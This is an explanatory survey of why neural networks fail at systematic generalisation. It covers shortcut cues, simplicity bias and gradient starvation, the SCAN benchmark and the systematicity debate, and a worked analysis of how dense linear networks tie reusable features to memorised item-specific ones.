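# Compositional and entangled features in neural networks: when shortcuts block systematic generalisation

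## Features, shortcuts and unseen combinations

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before it and passes on a result. During training, the network processes examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs are, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Trained networks usually do well on new examples that resemble the old ones, but new combinations of familiar things are harder. For example, a network trained on red squares and blue circles may fail on a red circle, even though its training included many red shapes and many circles.

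Systematic generalisation is correct behaviour on new combinations of ingredients that all occurred in training. Work on language mostly calls this compositional generalisation. Li (2022), in *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization*, gives the example of a model that learns from blue rectangles and green triangles and then encounters blue triangles, and notes that people handle this easily but deep networks do not. One explanation is that the training data allowed the network to lower its loss in an easier way, without learning features that recombine.

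### A grid of colours and shapes

In a simple example, each image shows a square, a circle or a triangle in red, green or blue, and a network has to name the shape. Colour and shape are *factors*, properties that vary across the inputs, and red is one *value* of the factor colour. A *combination* (or conjunction) is a set of values that occur together, such as red and square. There are nine combinations here, and an experimenter trains the network on some of them and holds out the rest for testing.

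A *feature* is a property of the input that the network's internal activity tracks, either in one unit or in a pattern across many. A feature is *composable*, or disentangled, if it responds to one factor in the same way regardless of the others, as when it responds to red equally in squares and circles. An *entangled* feature responds to one factor in a way that depends on another, or represents a whole combination. For example, a unit that switches on only for red squares is entangled. It is also *item-specific*, because it identifies one combination and carries no information about any other.

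The tidiest composable scheme is a *linearly factored representation*, in which the list of numbers (the vector) that encodes a red circle is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for circle. With r, g, s and c for red, green, square and circle,

(r + s) − (g + s) + (g + c) = r + c,

so the codes for red squares, green squares and green circles between them fix the code for red circles. Having such a code is one thing and using it another. Researchers call a factor *decodable* when a simple classifier, known as a probe, can recover it from the network's activity, and a factor can be decodable while the network's answers ignore it.

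### One shape per colour

Suppose that training includes only red squares, green circles and blue triangles. A network can name the shape from its outline, or it can ignore the outline and answer "square" for red, "circle" for green and "triangle" for blue. Both rules are correct on every training image. The loss depends only on those answers, so it is zero for both rules, and more images of the same three kinds would not change this. The rules give different answers only for the other six combinations of these colours and shapes, where the colour rule is always wrong.

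In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) prove a general version. They call this training set the diagonal, after its place in the grid. Some weight settings give zero loss when the whole grid is labelled by colour, and others do so when it is labelled by shape. These two sets of settings do not overlap, but both lie within the set that gives zero loss on the diagonal. Training on the diagonal can therefore produce a colour rule, a shape rule or something else.

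They also ran the experiment, using computer-drawn objects with three labels. In training, colour, size, shape and orientation each matched the label perfectly. Three quite different kinds of network, each trained ten times from different random starting weights, all favoured colour. When colour defined the correct label, their accuracy over the whole grid of combinations was close to 100%. For two of the three kinds, accuracy on every other cue was 1/3, which is the score of a pure colour rule, because colour agrees with any other cue in a third of the cells. All four cues predicted the training labels equally well, so a difference in predictiveness cannot explain the preference for colour.

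### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

The colour rule on the diagonal is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. The paper narrows down the possible rules in stages. Only some rules fit the training data, and only some of those also pass an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, which uses new examples from the same source, as in an ordinary random split into training and test data. Shortcuts and the intended rule both get this far, but only the intended rule also passes an out-of-distribution test, whose examples differ systematically from the training data.

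Their example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new images that follow this pattern. When location no longer predicts the object, its accuracy falls to random guessing, so it had learned to use location rather than shape. Shape, location and the number of white pixels are at least three rules that fit the training images, since the moons are smaller. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account of the same work in The Gradient, concludes that location and shape were both valid solutions in training, and that there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. People expect it to because they sort objects by shape themselves.

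Networks trained on images also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but fail to recognise them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common among patients at some hospitals than at others.

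A *spurious correlation* makes a shortcut possible. This is a statistical link between a cue and the label that holds in training but not in the cases of interest. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalises this by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. Among examples with a given label, the core part has the same distribution in training and test, but the spurious part does not. In the grid, a square always has four equal sides, but it is always red on the diagonal and never red in the held-out cells.

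Whether an unseen combination of features counts as a problem of spurious correlation or of composition depends partly on what the network must predict. The formal definition in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) covers only factors relevant to the task, and requires that the training and test sets share no combination of them. A held-out red circle is a compositional test under this definition if the network must name both colour and shape. If it must name only the shape, the same image tests whether the network has learned to ignore colour.

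### Two shapes per colour

Now let each colour appear with two shapes, equally often.

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | trained | held out | trained |
| Green | trained | trained | held out |
| Blue | held out | trained | trained |

Colour no longer determines shape, but it still helps to predict it. A red object in training is a square half the time and a triangle half the time, so a network that uses only colour can be right in 1/2 of cases, against 1/3 for guessing among all three shapes. The usual loss for such tasks, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing among all three shapes gives a loss of ln 3, about 1.10, while guessing from colour gives ln 2, about 0.69. Reading the shape itself can reduce the loss to zero. Colour alone therefore removes more than a third of the loss, and the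 remaining loss, roughly two thirds, pushes the network towards using shape.

The colour rule scores 0 on the held-out combinations. A network that has learned "red means square or triangle" will never answer "circle" for a red object, but every red object in the test is a circle. The test pairs a colour only with the shape it never appeared with in training, so the shortcut does worse than chance.

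A rule that is right half the time is not yet a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because it does badly on an ordinary test too. The more realistic danger is a network that mainly uses shape but falls back on colour when the shape is unclear. Suppose the images are blurred, so that the outline gives the right shape 80% of the time and each wrong shape 10% of the time. A network that uses only the outline is 80% accurate. Red circles never appear in training, so a network that also uses colour can choose between square and triangle whenever a red object looks like a circle. This raises training accuracy to 85% and also raises accuracy on any ordinary test, but accuracy on red circles drops from 80% to 0. The best possible rule for the training distribution therefore rules out the held-out combinations altogether, and the loss does not penalise a network for learning it.

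Even with sharp images, the six training cells do not settle what the network should do with the other three. The rule "name the shape" has zero training loss, but so does "name the shape, but call red circles triangles". *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that any two learning methods that choose from equally large sets of functions have equal chances of recovering the correct rule of combination, when those chances are summed over every possible rule. A method that does better on some compositional problems therefore does worse on others. The sum includes absurd rules as well as sensible ones, so the theorem does not predict that networks will fail on real problems. It does mean that the training cells are not enough for success, which also depends on the network's *inductive bias*, everything in its design and training that favours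 one rule over another when both fit the training data.

The experimenter also controls *combination coverage*, meaning which combinations appear in training and what share of the total they make up. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested image generators on larger grids, with four or eight shapes and eight or sixteen colours. Accuracy on held-out pairs of colour and shape levelled off once each shape had appeared in about six colours on average. In the three-by-three grid above, the average is only two. The choice of cells can also matter. With four shapes, eight colours and half the combinations in training, four random choices of cells gave 100% accuracy and a fifth gave 87.5%, although different training runs on a single choice varied even more, from 68.8% to 100%.

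### Two different failures

Discussions of this subject often conflate two kinds of failure. The network may rely on the wrong factor, or it may memorise whole combinations of factors.

A network that uses colour to name shapes relies on a shortcut, even if its colour feature responds to red in squares, circles and triangles alike and is therefore composable. Disentangling its features further would not help, because the problem is which feature determines the answer.

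A network with a separate detector for each training combination fails for another reason. Its red-square detector is entangled, and it carries no information about red circles. If the detectors respond only to exact matches, a red circle activates none of them, and the network is left to guess. The two failures therefore leave different marks on the held-out cells, at least in idealised form:

| How the network answers | Six training cells | Three held-out cells |
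|---|---|---|
| By shape | 1 | 1 |
| By colour | 1/2 | 0 |
| By exact match to a stored combination | 1 | 1/3 |
| At random | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Real detectors usually respond to partial matches, so a network can classify an unseen red circle correctly using only memorised combinations. A red circle shares its colour with red squares and red triangles, and its shape with green circles and blue circles. If colour and shape count equally, "circle" gets two partial matches, while "square" and "triangle" get one each. The network gets the shape wrong only when colour counts more than twice as much as shape.

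*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) presents a way to measure the two tendencies separately. The objects are green or purple diamonds and circles. Green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The test item is always a green circle, which the learner never sees in training. To find out whether a learner prefers colour or shape, the researchers train it on green diamonds and purple circles, where both features predict the name equally well.

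Experimenters measure reliance on whole combinations by how much a learner's accuracy on green circles falls when purple circles are added to its training data. When training includes green and purple diamonds but no circles, a learner that follows the colour rule calls a green circle "dax". A learner that compares new objects with stored examples gives the same answer, because colour is the only feature that matches. Once purple circles are added, the first learner has no reason to change its answer. For the second, the green circle is now equally close to a green "dax" and a circular "fep", so its accuracy falls to chance.

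In a simple version where the two factors were equally easy to learn, a linear classifier showed no fall and a method based purely on similarity showed a large one. Small neural networks came in between, and larger ones relied more on stored examples. Since neither factor was easier to learn, a preference for the wrong one cannot explain the result. Dasgupta and colleagues also point out that the correlation between two factors is not enough to predict behaviour, because training sets with the same correlation can contain different combinations, and networks trained on them then extrapolate differently.

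Whether a feature counts as entangled depends on the factors used to describe the images. In the star-and-moon images, neither height nor left-right position predicts the label alone, but the two together do. The location rule is therefore a conjunction if the factors are height and left-right position, but a single cue if they are location and shape.

### The systematicity challenge and the SCAN test

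In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that connectionist models, which are networks of weighted units, could not explain why anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might know only one of these sentences, because each phrase can be learned without the others, but native speakers understand both. Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed that this is because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. A network can have both abilities, but nothing in the connectionist architecture requires a network with one to have the other. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, although a symbolic system might run on such a network.

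Systematic behaviour alone does not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge, which also requires an explanation of that behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind that stored them as a list would behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why every such mind has all four. Similarly, nine separate detectors, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, would cover every case without explaining why they are all covered. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations and criticise most tests for examining only behaviour.

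Symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's reply that a machine can compute over parts such as "John", "Mary" and "loves" and still be unable to form some combinations of them. Goodale and Mascarenhas agree that someone could contrive such a machine, but argue that it would need extra rules to create the gaps, whereas a network needs extra structure to avoid them.

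Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on thought experiments. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned one of them into a test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands, such as "walk twice" or "jump opposite left", and the network must translate each into a sequence of actions. In the best-known version, the training set includes "jump" only as a single command, along with every command for the other verbs. The test commands combine "jump" with other words. The best of the recurrent networks they tried, which read a command word by word, got 1.2% of these right. When the same commands were split at random between training and test, the best network got 99.8%.

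This looks more like the second failure, memorising, than the first, because there was no rival factor to mislead the network. The network had learned "jump" as an isolated item. Its internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was not close to any other.

Other models have since beaten the 2018 figure, but some plain networks trained from scratch on this split still fail. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that two-layer transformers, small versions of the design behind current language models, scored zero. Different training removes this failure. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) report that a transformer trained in the ordinary way got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong, while the same architecture got 0.22% wrong when trained on a stream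 of small tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings. The second model still failed completely on commands that called for longer action sequences than those in training.

Researchers disagree about how much this settles. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) judge that large models now show a good deal of compositionality and that the gap between networks and people is smaller than ever. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested Lake and Baroni's 2023 method and found that it performed poorly on rules only slightly different from those in its training, and behaved unsystematically even on many problems of the kind it was trained on. They also argue that a better score would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, because Lake and Baroni never say what in the training guarantees systematic behaviour or explains it when it appears.

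## The view that networks settle for the easiest cue that fits

The networks of Scimeca and colleagues preferred colour to equally predictive cues. The best-developed explanation is that gradient descent, the usual training method, picks up the easiest cue first, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. Once that cue gives the right answers, the loss is close to zero, so training does little to push the network towards any other cue. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

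Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, repeat a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can reach zero training loss on the book by learning chess or by following the arrows. They think following the arrows is harmful only because training then no longer pushes the network to learn chess, which it could still learn from the games in the book.

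### How a strong cue starves a weak one

Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The network gives each input a score f, and the sign of the score is its answer. The product m = y·f is the *margin*, which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the network becomes more confident. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)).

Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the slope of this loss. Each example therefore pulls on the weights with a force of 1/(1 + e^m). The pull is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2, and only 0.00005 at a margin of 10. It depends on the total margin, whichever cue produced it, so when colour makes the network confident about an example, that example also stops teaching it about shape. (A generative classifier, which has to model the whole input, does not stop in this way.)

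Now suppose the network receives colour as +3 or −3 and shape as +1 or −1, and both always match the label in training. The score is a weighted sum of the two. Each example changes the colour weight three times as much as the shape weight, so if both start from zero, the colour weight stays three times as large however long training lasts.

When the weights are 3 for colour and 1 for shape, a normal item scores 3×3 + 1×1 = 10. On an item whose colour and shape point to different classes, colour contributes 9 and shape contributes 1 in the opposite direction. The network therefore gets every conflicting item wrong, even though it has learned shape with the right sign. Colour is three times as strong as shape but has nine times the influence, because the stronger cue gets a larger weight, which then multiplies a larger input.

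The starvation also keeps the shape weight small. Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, with small steps. If shape is the only cue, its weight reaches 4.57 at time 100. With colour present, it reaches only 0.69 by then, because the margin is already 6.9 and each example's pull has dropped to 0.001.

### When a few training items conflict

More training cannot help in that example, since no training item ever sets colour against shape. So let colour point to the wrong class in 5% of the training items. One natural solution is the *maximum-margin* one, the smallest weights that give every training item a margin of at least 1. Here that requires

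3w_colour + w_shape ≥ 1 and −3w_colour + w_shape ≥ 1,

and the smallest weights that satisfy both are 0 for colour and 1 for shape. The maximum-margin solution ignores colour completely.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on a linear model does head towards this solution whenever some linear rule fits all the training data. It gets there very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically falls only as 1/log t. In the example, the two cues contribute these amounts to the score:

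| Training time | Colour | Shape | Conflicting items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.3 | wrong |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | wrong |
| 100 | 1.5 | 3.6 | right |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 6.0 | right |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 13.0 | right |

Shape's contribution overtakes colour's at about time 23. The network never unlearns colour, whose contribution settles at ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.5, while shape's keeps growing slowly. Colour's contribution is about a quarter of shape's at time 1,000 and about a ninth at time 1,000,000. Most people would have stopped training by time 1,000, when the loss is already near 0.001.

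Colour has a head start because its weight initially grows 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7 times as fast as shape's. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition for a simplified network, in which the spurious cue's strength, discounted for how often it misleads, must exceed the intended cue's strength. In the example, colour would lose its head start only if it matched the label in fewer than two thirds of the items.

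In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved in general that the spurious cue's share fades as 1/ln t, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. To isolate the effect in neural networks, they started from a balanced set of images and duplicated those in which the spurious cue matched the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating images does not change the maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious cue.

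The example is too optimistic because it has only two cues. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 items with 300 inputs each. One input always matched the label, another was ten times as large and matched it 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model was right on every training item but scored below 40% on a test in which the larger input was usually wrong. The model can use the noise to fit the few training items where this shortcut fails. Puli, Zhang and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution for such data can therefore depend more on the shortcut than on the input that is always right, in which case longer training would not remove the shortcut.

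### Simple cues against complex ones

In these linear examples, colour is easier only because it is larger. A cue can also be easier because it needs a simpler rule. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it as well as possible. The boundary needs one piece if one class lies to the left of zero and the other to the right, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along a line.

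Their inputs had 50 coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One simple coordinate needed a single piece, and each of the 49 complex ones had five bands. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they replaced a coordinate's values with those from other, randomly chosen examples. Replacing the simple coordinate's values reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while replacing the values of all 49 complex ones had no effect, even though the networks learned the complex coordinates perfectly well when the simple one was absent. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates.

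They found the same pattern in images. Each picture had a handwritten digit from MNIST at the top and a photograph from CIFAR-10 below it. A zero always appeared with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit. One of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy, so they were not too hard for it.

Shah and colleagues also tested networks on data where the simple cue was less accurate than the alternatives. They added noise so that the simple coordinate could give at most 95% accuracy, while every seven-band coordinate still allowed 100%. The networks relied only on the noisy coordinate and scored about 95% on ordinary test data, even after a search over the training settings. The preference for a simple cue therefore lowered accuracy on data like the training set, whereas Nagarajan's and Puli's results concern shortcuts that fail on unusual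 data.

Pezeshki and colleagues developed a theory of starvation for networks so wide that their features barely change during training. They defined a feature's strength by how the training examples vary along it, and proved for two coupled features that strengthening the dominant one weakens the network's final response to the other. In a small demonstration, they trained a network on two crescents of points that no straight line could separate, and it learned a curved boundary that depended on both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, the network instead learned a nearly straight boundary that depended on only one coordinate. Longer training, several kinds of regularisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curve.

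Their best-known result is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. The task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digits' colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, and ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy. But a quarter of the labels in this dataset are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour was therefore the more predictive cue in training, and any good statistical method would have used it.

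More telling evidence came from penalising large output scores, which keeps the margins small so that the network continues to learn from the examples. Accuracy rose to 68.4%, and the network still relied on colour as much as before when images contained only colour. It had learned to use shape without giving up the shortcut, as the theory predicts if starvation had kept shape out. The strength of the penalty was chosen with access to the test data, so the result shows that the penalty can work but is weaker evidence of how well it would work on an unknown shortcut.

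In a task that involved recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the intended cue, hair colour, was fully sufficient. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Networks trained in the ordinary way were 94.6% accurate on average, but only 40.4% accurate on blond men.

### Availability and predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, object that "strength" in this theory mixes two properties of a cue: *predictivity*, how often it matches the label, and *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary these properties separately, they built inputs from two hidden cues, an intended one that matched the label 90% of the time and a potential shortcut that was no more predictive but larger. Even an ideal classifier uses both cues to some extent when they are correlated, so the researchers measured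 how much more each network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did.

When two cues were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was 64 times as large, they over-relied on it even though it was right only 85% of the time, and deeper networks did so more. A standard image network showed the same bias on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, favouring the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive than the smaller shape's. With photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks better at recognising birds in the wrong setting.

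Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were almost unbiased, and that the bias appeared once they added a single layer of nonlinear units. The worked example is linear but strongly biased because its data are different. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the two classes overlap, so the logistic loss has one best setting of the weights, and making a cue three times larger makes its best weight three times smaller. In the worked example, both cues are perfect, so no finite setting is best and the course of training determines how much each cue counts. Making a cue larger can therefore bias a linear model only when the model can fit every example.

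"Easy" also needs a definition that does not depend on the outcome, or the claim that networks prefer easy cues is circular. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a simple feature, and measures simplicity by the number of input bits that a rule must combine. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) ties simplicity to the largest direction of variation in the spurious cue, much like the size of colour in the worked example. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimates availability on realistic images from how closely a cue matches the patterns that a given network learns fastest, so availability depends on both the cue and the network. Measures like these can be fixed before training, so their predictions can turn out wrong, but nobody has shown that they rank the same cues in the same order.

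### How far newer work supports the account

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that, in the original theory, Pezeshki and colleagues proved a weaker final response but did not directly show that the gradients shrink during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the training itself. In their data, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, and a third input, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a small share λ of examples. The shortcut is simpler because it predicts most labels by itself.

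They prove that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The resulting large margins suppress the intended rule, even when the network has seen enough examples to learn that rule if the shortcut were absent. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut works and to 0% where it fails. The full proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When λ stays constant, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the intended rule in a separate set of units and keeps the shortcut as well. This resembles the result in the table above, where shape overtakes colour but colour remains.

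The argument also extends to transformers. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that the loss curves much more sharply in directions that carry syntax than in those that carry meaning, so syntax dominates the early updates and slows the learning of meaning.

Whether more data helps depends on whether the new data contain exceptions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule and a list of corrections. A simple rule is short but may need many corrections, and the list of corrections grows with the dataset while the rule stays the same length. With more data, a crude shortcut may therefore no longer give the shortest description. But a complicated, unreliable cue may also begin to give the shortest one, in which case less data would have been safer. In their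 experiments, networks moved from one cue to another in the order the theory predicts.

The optimiser also affects simplicity bias, which counts against the idea that the bias is a property of neural networks themselves. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a weak cue can produce steps as large as those from a strong one. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that, on a simple dataset, plain gradient descent learns a straight boundary from one cue, while a simplified version of Adam learns a bent boundary from two cues. Adam also did better than plain gradient descent on six benchmarks with spurious correlations, including a version of the digit-and-photograph task.

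Pezeshki and colleagues had tried Adam on their crescents without success, and the worked example suggests why the benefit might vary. If both weights grow equally fast, colour outweighs shape by 3 to 1 on a conflicting item instead of 9 to 1, but the network still answers by colour.

Higher learning rates can also weaken a shortcut. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* tracked single units during training and found that their reliance on the spurious cue built up, then dropped after one large update. Examples where the cue pointed to the wrong label probably caused that update. If so, the training data must contain at least a few such examples for the drop to occur.

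In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on Shah's pairs of digits and photographs in successive rounds, restricting the directions in which their weights could move. Networks from later rounds carried much more information about the photographs. Training can therefore reach solutions that use the harder cue, so the original result describes a tendency of standard training. In language modelling, several other methods that Yunis designed to make networks learn different features did no better than combining networks from independent training runs.

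### The limit: whole combinations

This account explains which factor a network uses, but it explains much less about why a network would memorise whole combinations. In the grid with two shapes per colour, starvation is mild because most of the loss remains after the network learns colour. The network can remove the rest with one feature for circles of any colour or with separate detectors for green circles and blue circles, and the argument about margins gives no reason to expect one over the other.

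Simplicity bias should make networks less likely to memorise combinations, so it does not fill the gap. A detector for red squares combines two factors, which by most definitions makes it more complex than a feature for red or a feature for square. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, the rule that combines two inputs loses out. Yet the networks tested by Dasgupta and colleagues relied on stored combinations when both factors were equally easy, and the early SCAN networks learned "jump" as an isolated item without any competing cue. Separate factors may become the simplest solution only when the training data contain enough combinations, but that explanation depends on coverage and scale rather than starvation.

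Starvation does help explain one kind of memorisation. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the shortcut gave the right answer for most training items, and the model fitted the rest using their random noise. It got all of these exceptions right in training, but scored about 30% on new items that conflicted with the shortcut, compared with about 90% on items where the shortcut worked. It had memorised the individual exceptions. In their survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) likewise note that very large networks may memorise the examples that lack the shortcut instead of learning the relevant features.

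These are exceptions that a shortcut doesn't cover, but a network can also memorise when there is no shortcut. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) treats competition between cues and the fitting of irrelevant detail as separate problems, because the second can arise when no misleading cue is present. Breaking the correlation between colour and shape would remove the reason to answer by colour, but the network could still store its training combinations one by one.

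## The view that undivided networks tie reusable features to memorised ones

Networks often store whole combinations even when no cue is misleading, which starvation does not explain. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*. They study *dense* networks, in which all inputs and outputs share the same hidden units, and prove that on one family of datasets such a network always ties reusable features to features that identify single items. Gradient descent never finds a fully systematic solution, although one exists for every dataset in the family.

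The proof covers linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. Linear networks with a hidden layer still learn in stages, as nonlinear networks often do, and the equations that describe their learning can be solved exactly.

### Eight objects with serial numbers

In the main example, an agent has to reach one of eight objects. Each object is large or small, square or circular, and red or blue, and the network receives each of these features as +1 or −1. It also receives the object's position as eight numbers, only one of which is switched on. The position is an item-specific feature because it identifies a single object.

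The output has the same two parts. Some output numbers copy a feature, as if red always meant "turn left", and the rest stand for memorised routines, one for each object. The researchers can vary the number of features, the number of copies of the serial number, and the size of its signals.

A network can therefore produce the colour output either from the colour input or from the serial number, by memorising whether each object was red. Both methods, and any mixture of them, are always right in training. They differ on an object that was missing from training, because its serial-number input has never been switched on and the network has learned nothing from it.

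### Systematicity as rank

Jarvis and colleagues define systematicity through *rank*, the number of independent directions in a dataset. For a linear network, this is the smallest number of examples that can determine the whole mapping. The eight objects with their serial numbers have rank 8, since no object's input is a weighted sum of the others. A network therefore needs to train on all eight to learn the full problem.

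The three features alone have rank 3, so three objects can be enough to learn that part. They fail only if two of them are exact opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle, because a linear network receives the second as the first with its signs reversed. The second object avoids the first's opposite with probability 6/7, and the third avoids the opposites of both with probability 4/6, so three random objects are enough 57% of the time. Four fail only if they form two opposite pairs, which happens in 6 of the 70 possible selections, so four are enough 91% of the time, and five are always enough.

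The advantage grows with the number of features. Four features give sixteen objects, but in simulations by Jarvis and colleagues, five randomly chosen objects were enough to determine the feature part about 85% of the time.

Under this definition, a network generalises systematically when it finds the low-rank part of a larger problem and learns that part separately. A network that receives only the three features, with no serial numbers, gets all eight objects right after training on three of them, but Jarvis and colleagues do not call this systematic because there was no larger problem to separate the features from.

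### Why one mode carries both kinds of feature

The mathematics comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, who worked out how linear networks with hidden layers learn. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into *modes*. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and has a strength s that measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the data. (These are the singular vectors and singular values of the correlation matrix.)

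If the weights start small, the network learns the modes almost independently. Its own version of a mode, a, follows an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = a\* / (1 + (a\*/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)).

Here a₀ is the starting value, a\* the final value, t the training time, and τ a constant that depends on the learning rate. The mode barely changes for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes first.

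Jarvis and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset that has three features and three copies of the serial number in the input. The output has one feature, say colour, and one copy of the serial number. All signals have size 1. Their equations give three kinds of mode, and the last column shows when each is half learned if it starts at 0.001:

| Input pattern | Output pattern | Number of modes | Strength s | Half learned at |
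|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, and serial numbers grouped by colour | Colour, and serial numbers grouped by colour | 1 | 1.24 | 2.7 τ |
| Size or shape, and serial numbers grouped by it | Serial numbers only | 2 | 0.41 | 6.9 τ |
| Serial numbers only | Serial numbers only | 5 | 0.22 | 14.7 τ |

Only the first mode reaches the colour output. Across the eight objects, "this object is red" and "this is object 1, 2, 3 or 4" are true in exactly the same cases, so the colour input and the grouped serial numbers vary together, and gradient descent strengthens them together. The same is true of the outputs. The network therefore cannot learn to use colour without also learning to use the serial numbers.

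### How much comes from each

The size of the unwanted part is easy to calculate because gradient descent from very small weights ends at the *minimum-norm* solution, the input-output mapping with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the data.

Suppose that a share c of the colour output comes from the colour input, and the rest from the serial numbers. The colour input then needs a weight of c, which adds c² to the sum. Each object switches on three serial-number inputs, one per copy, so each of these needs a weight of size (1 − c)/3. There are 24 of them, and together they add 24 × (1 − c)²/9. The total is

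c² + (8/3)(1 − c)²,

which is smallest when c = 8/11. So 8/11 of the colour output comes from colour and 3/11 from the serial numbers. The sum of squares is 0.73, compared with 1 for the fully systematic solution and 2.67 for serial numbers alone. The network prefers a mixture because spreading the work over many small weights makes the sum smaller.

Solving the full matrix equation, which uses an 8-by-8 table of how similar each pair of objects is, confirms the result. The table multiplies the pattern "+1 for red, −1 for blue" by 11. The features contribute 8 of this and the serial numbers 3, so their weights are 8/11 and 3/11. The equations of Jarvis and colleagues give the same weights.

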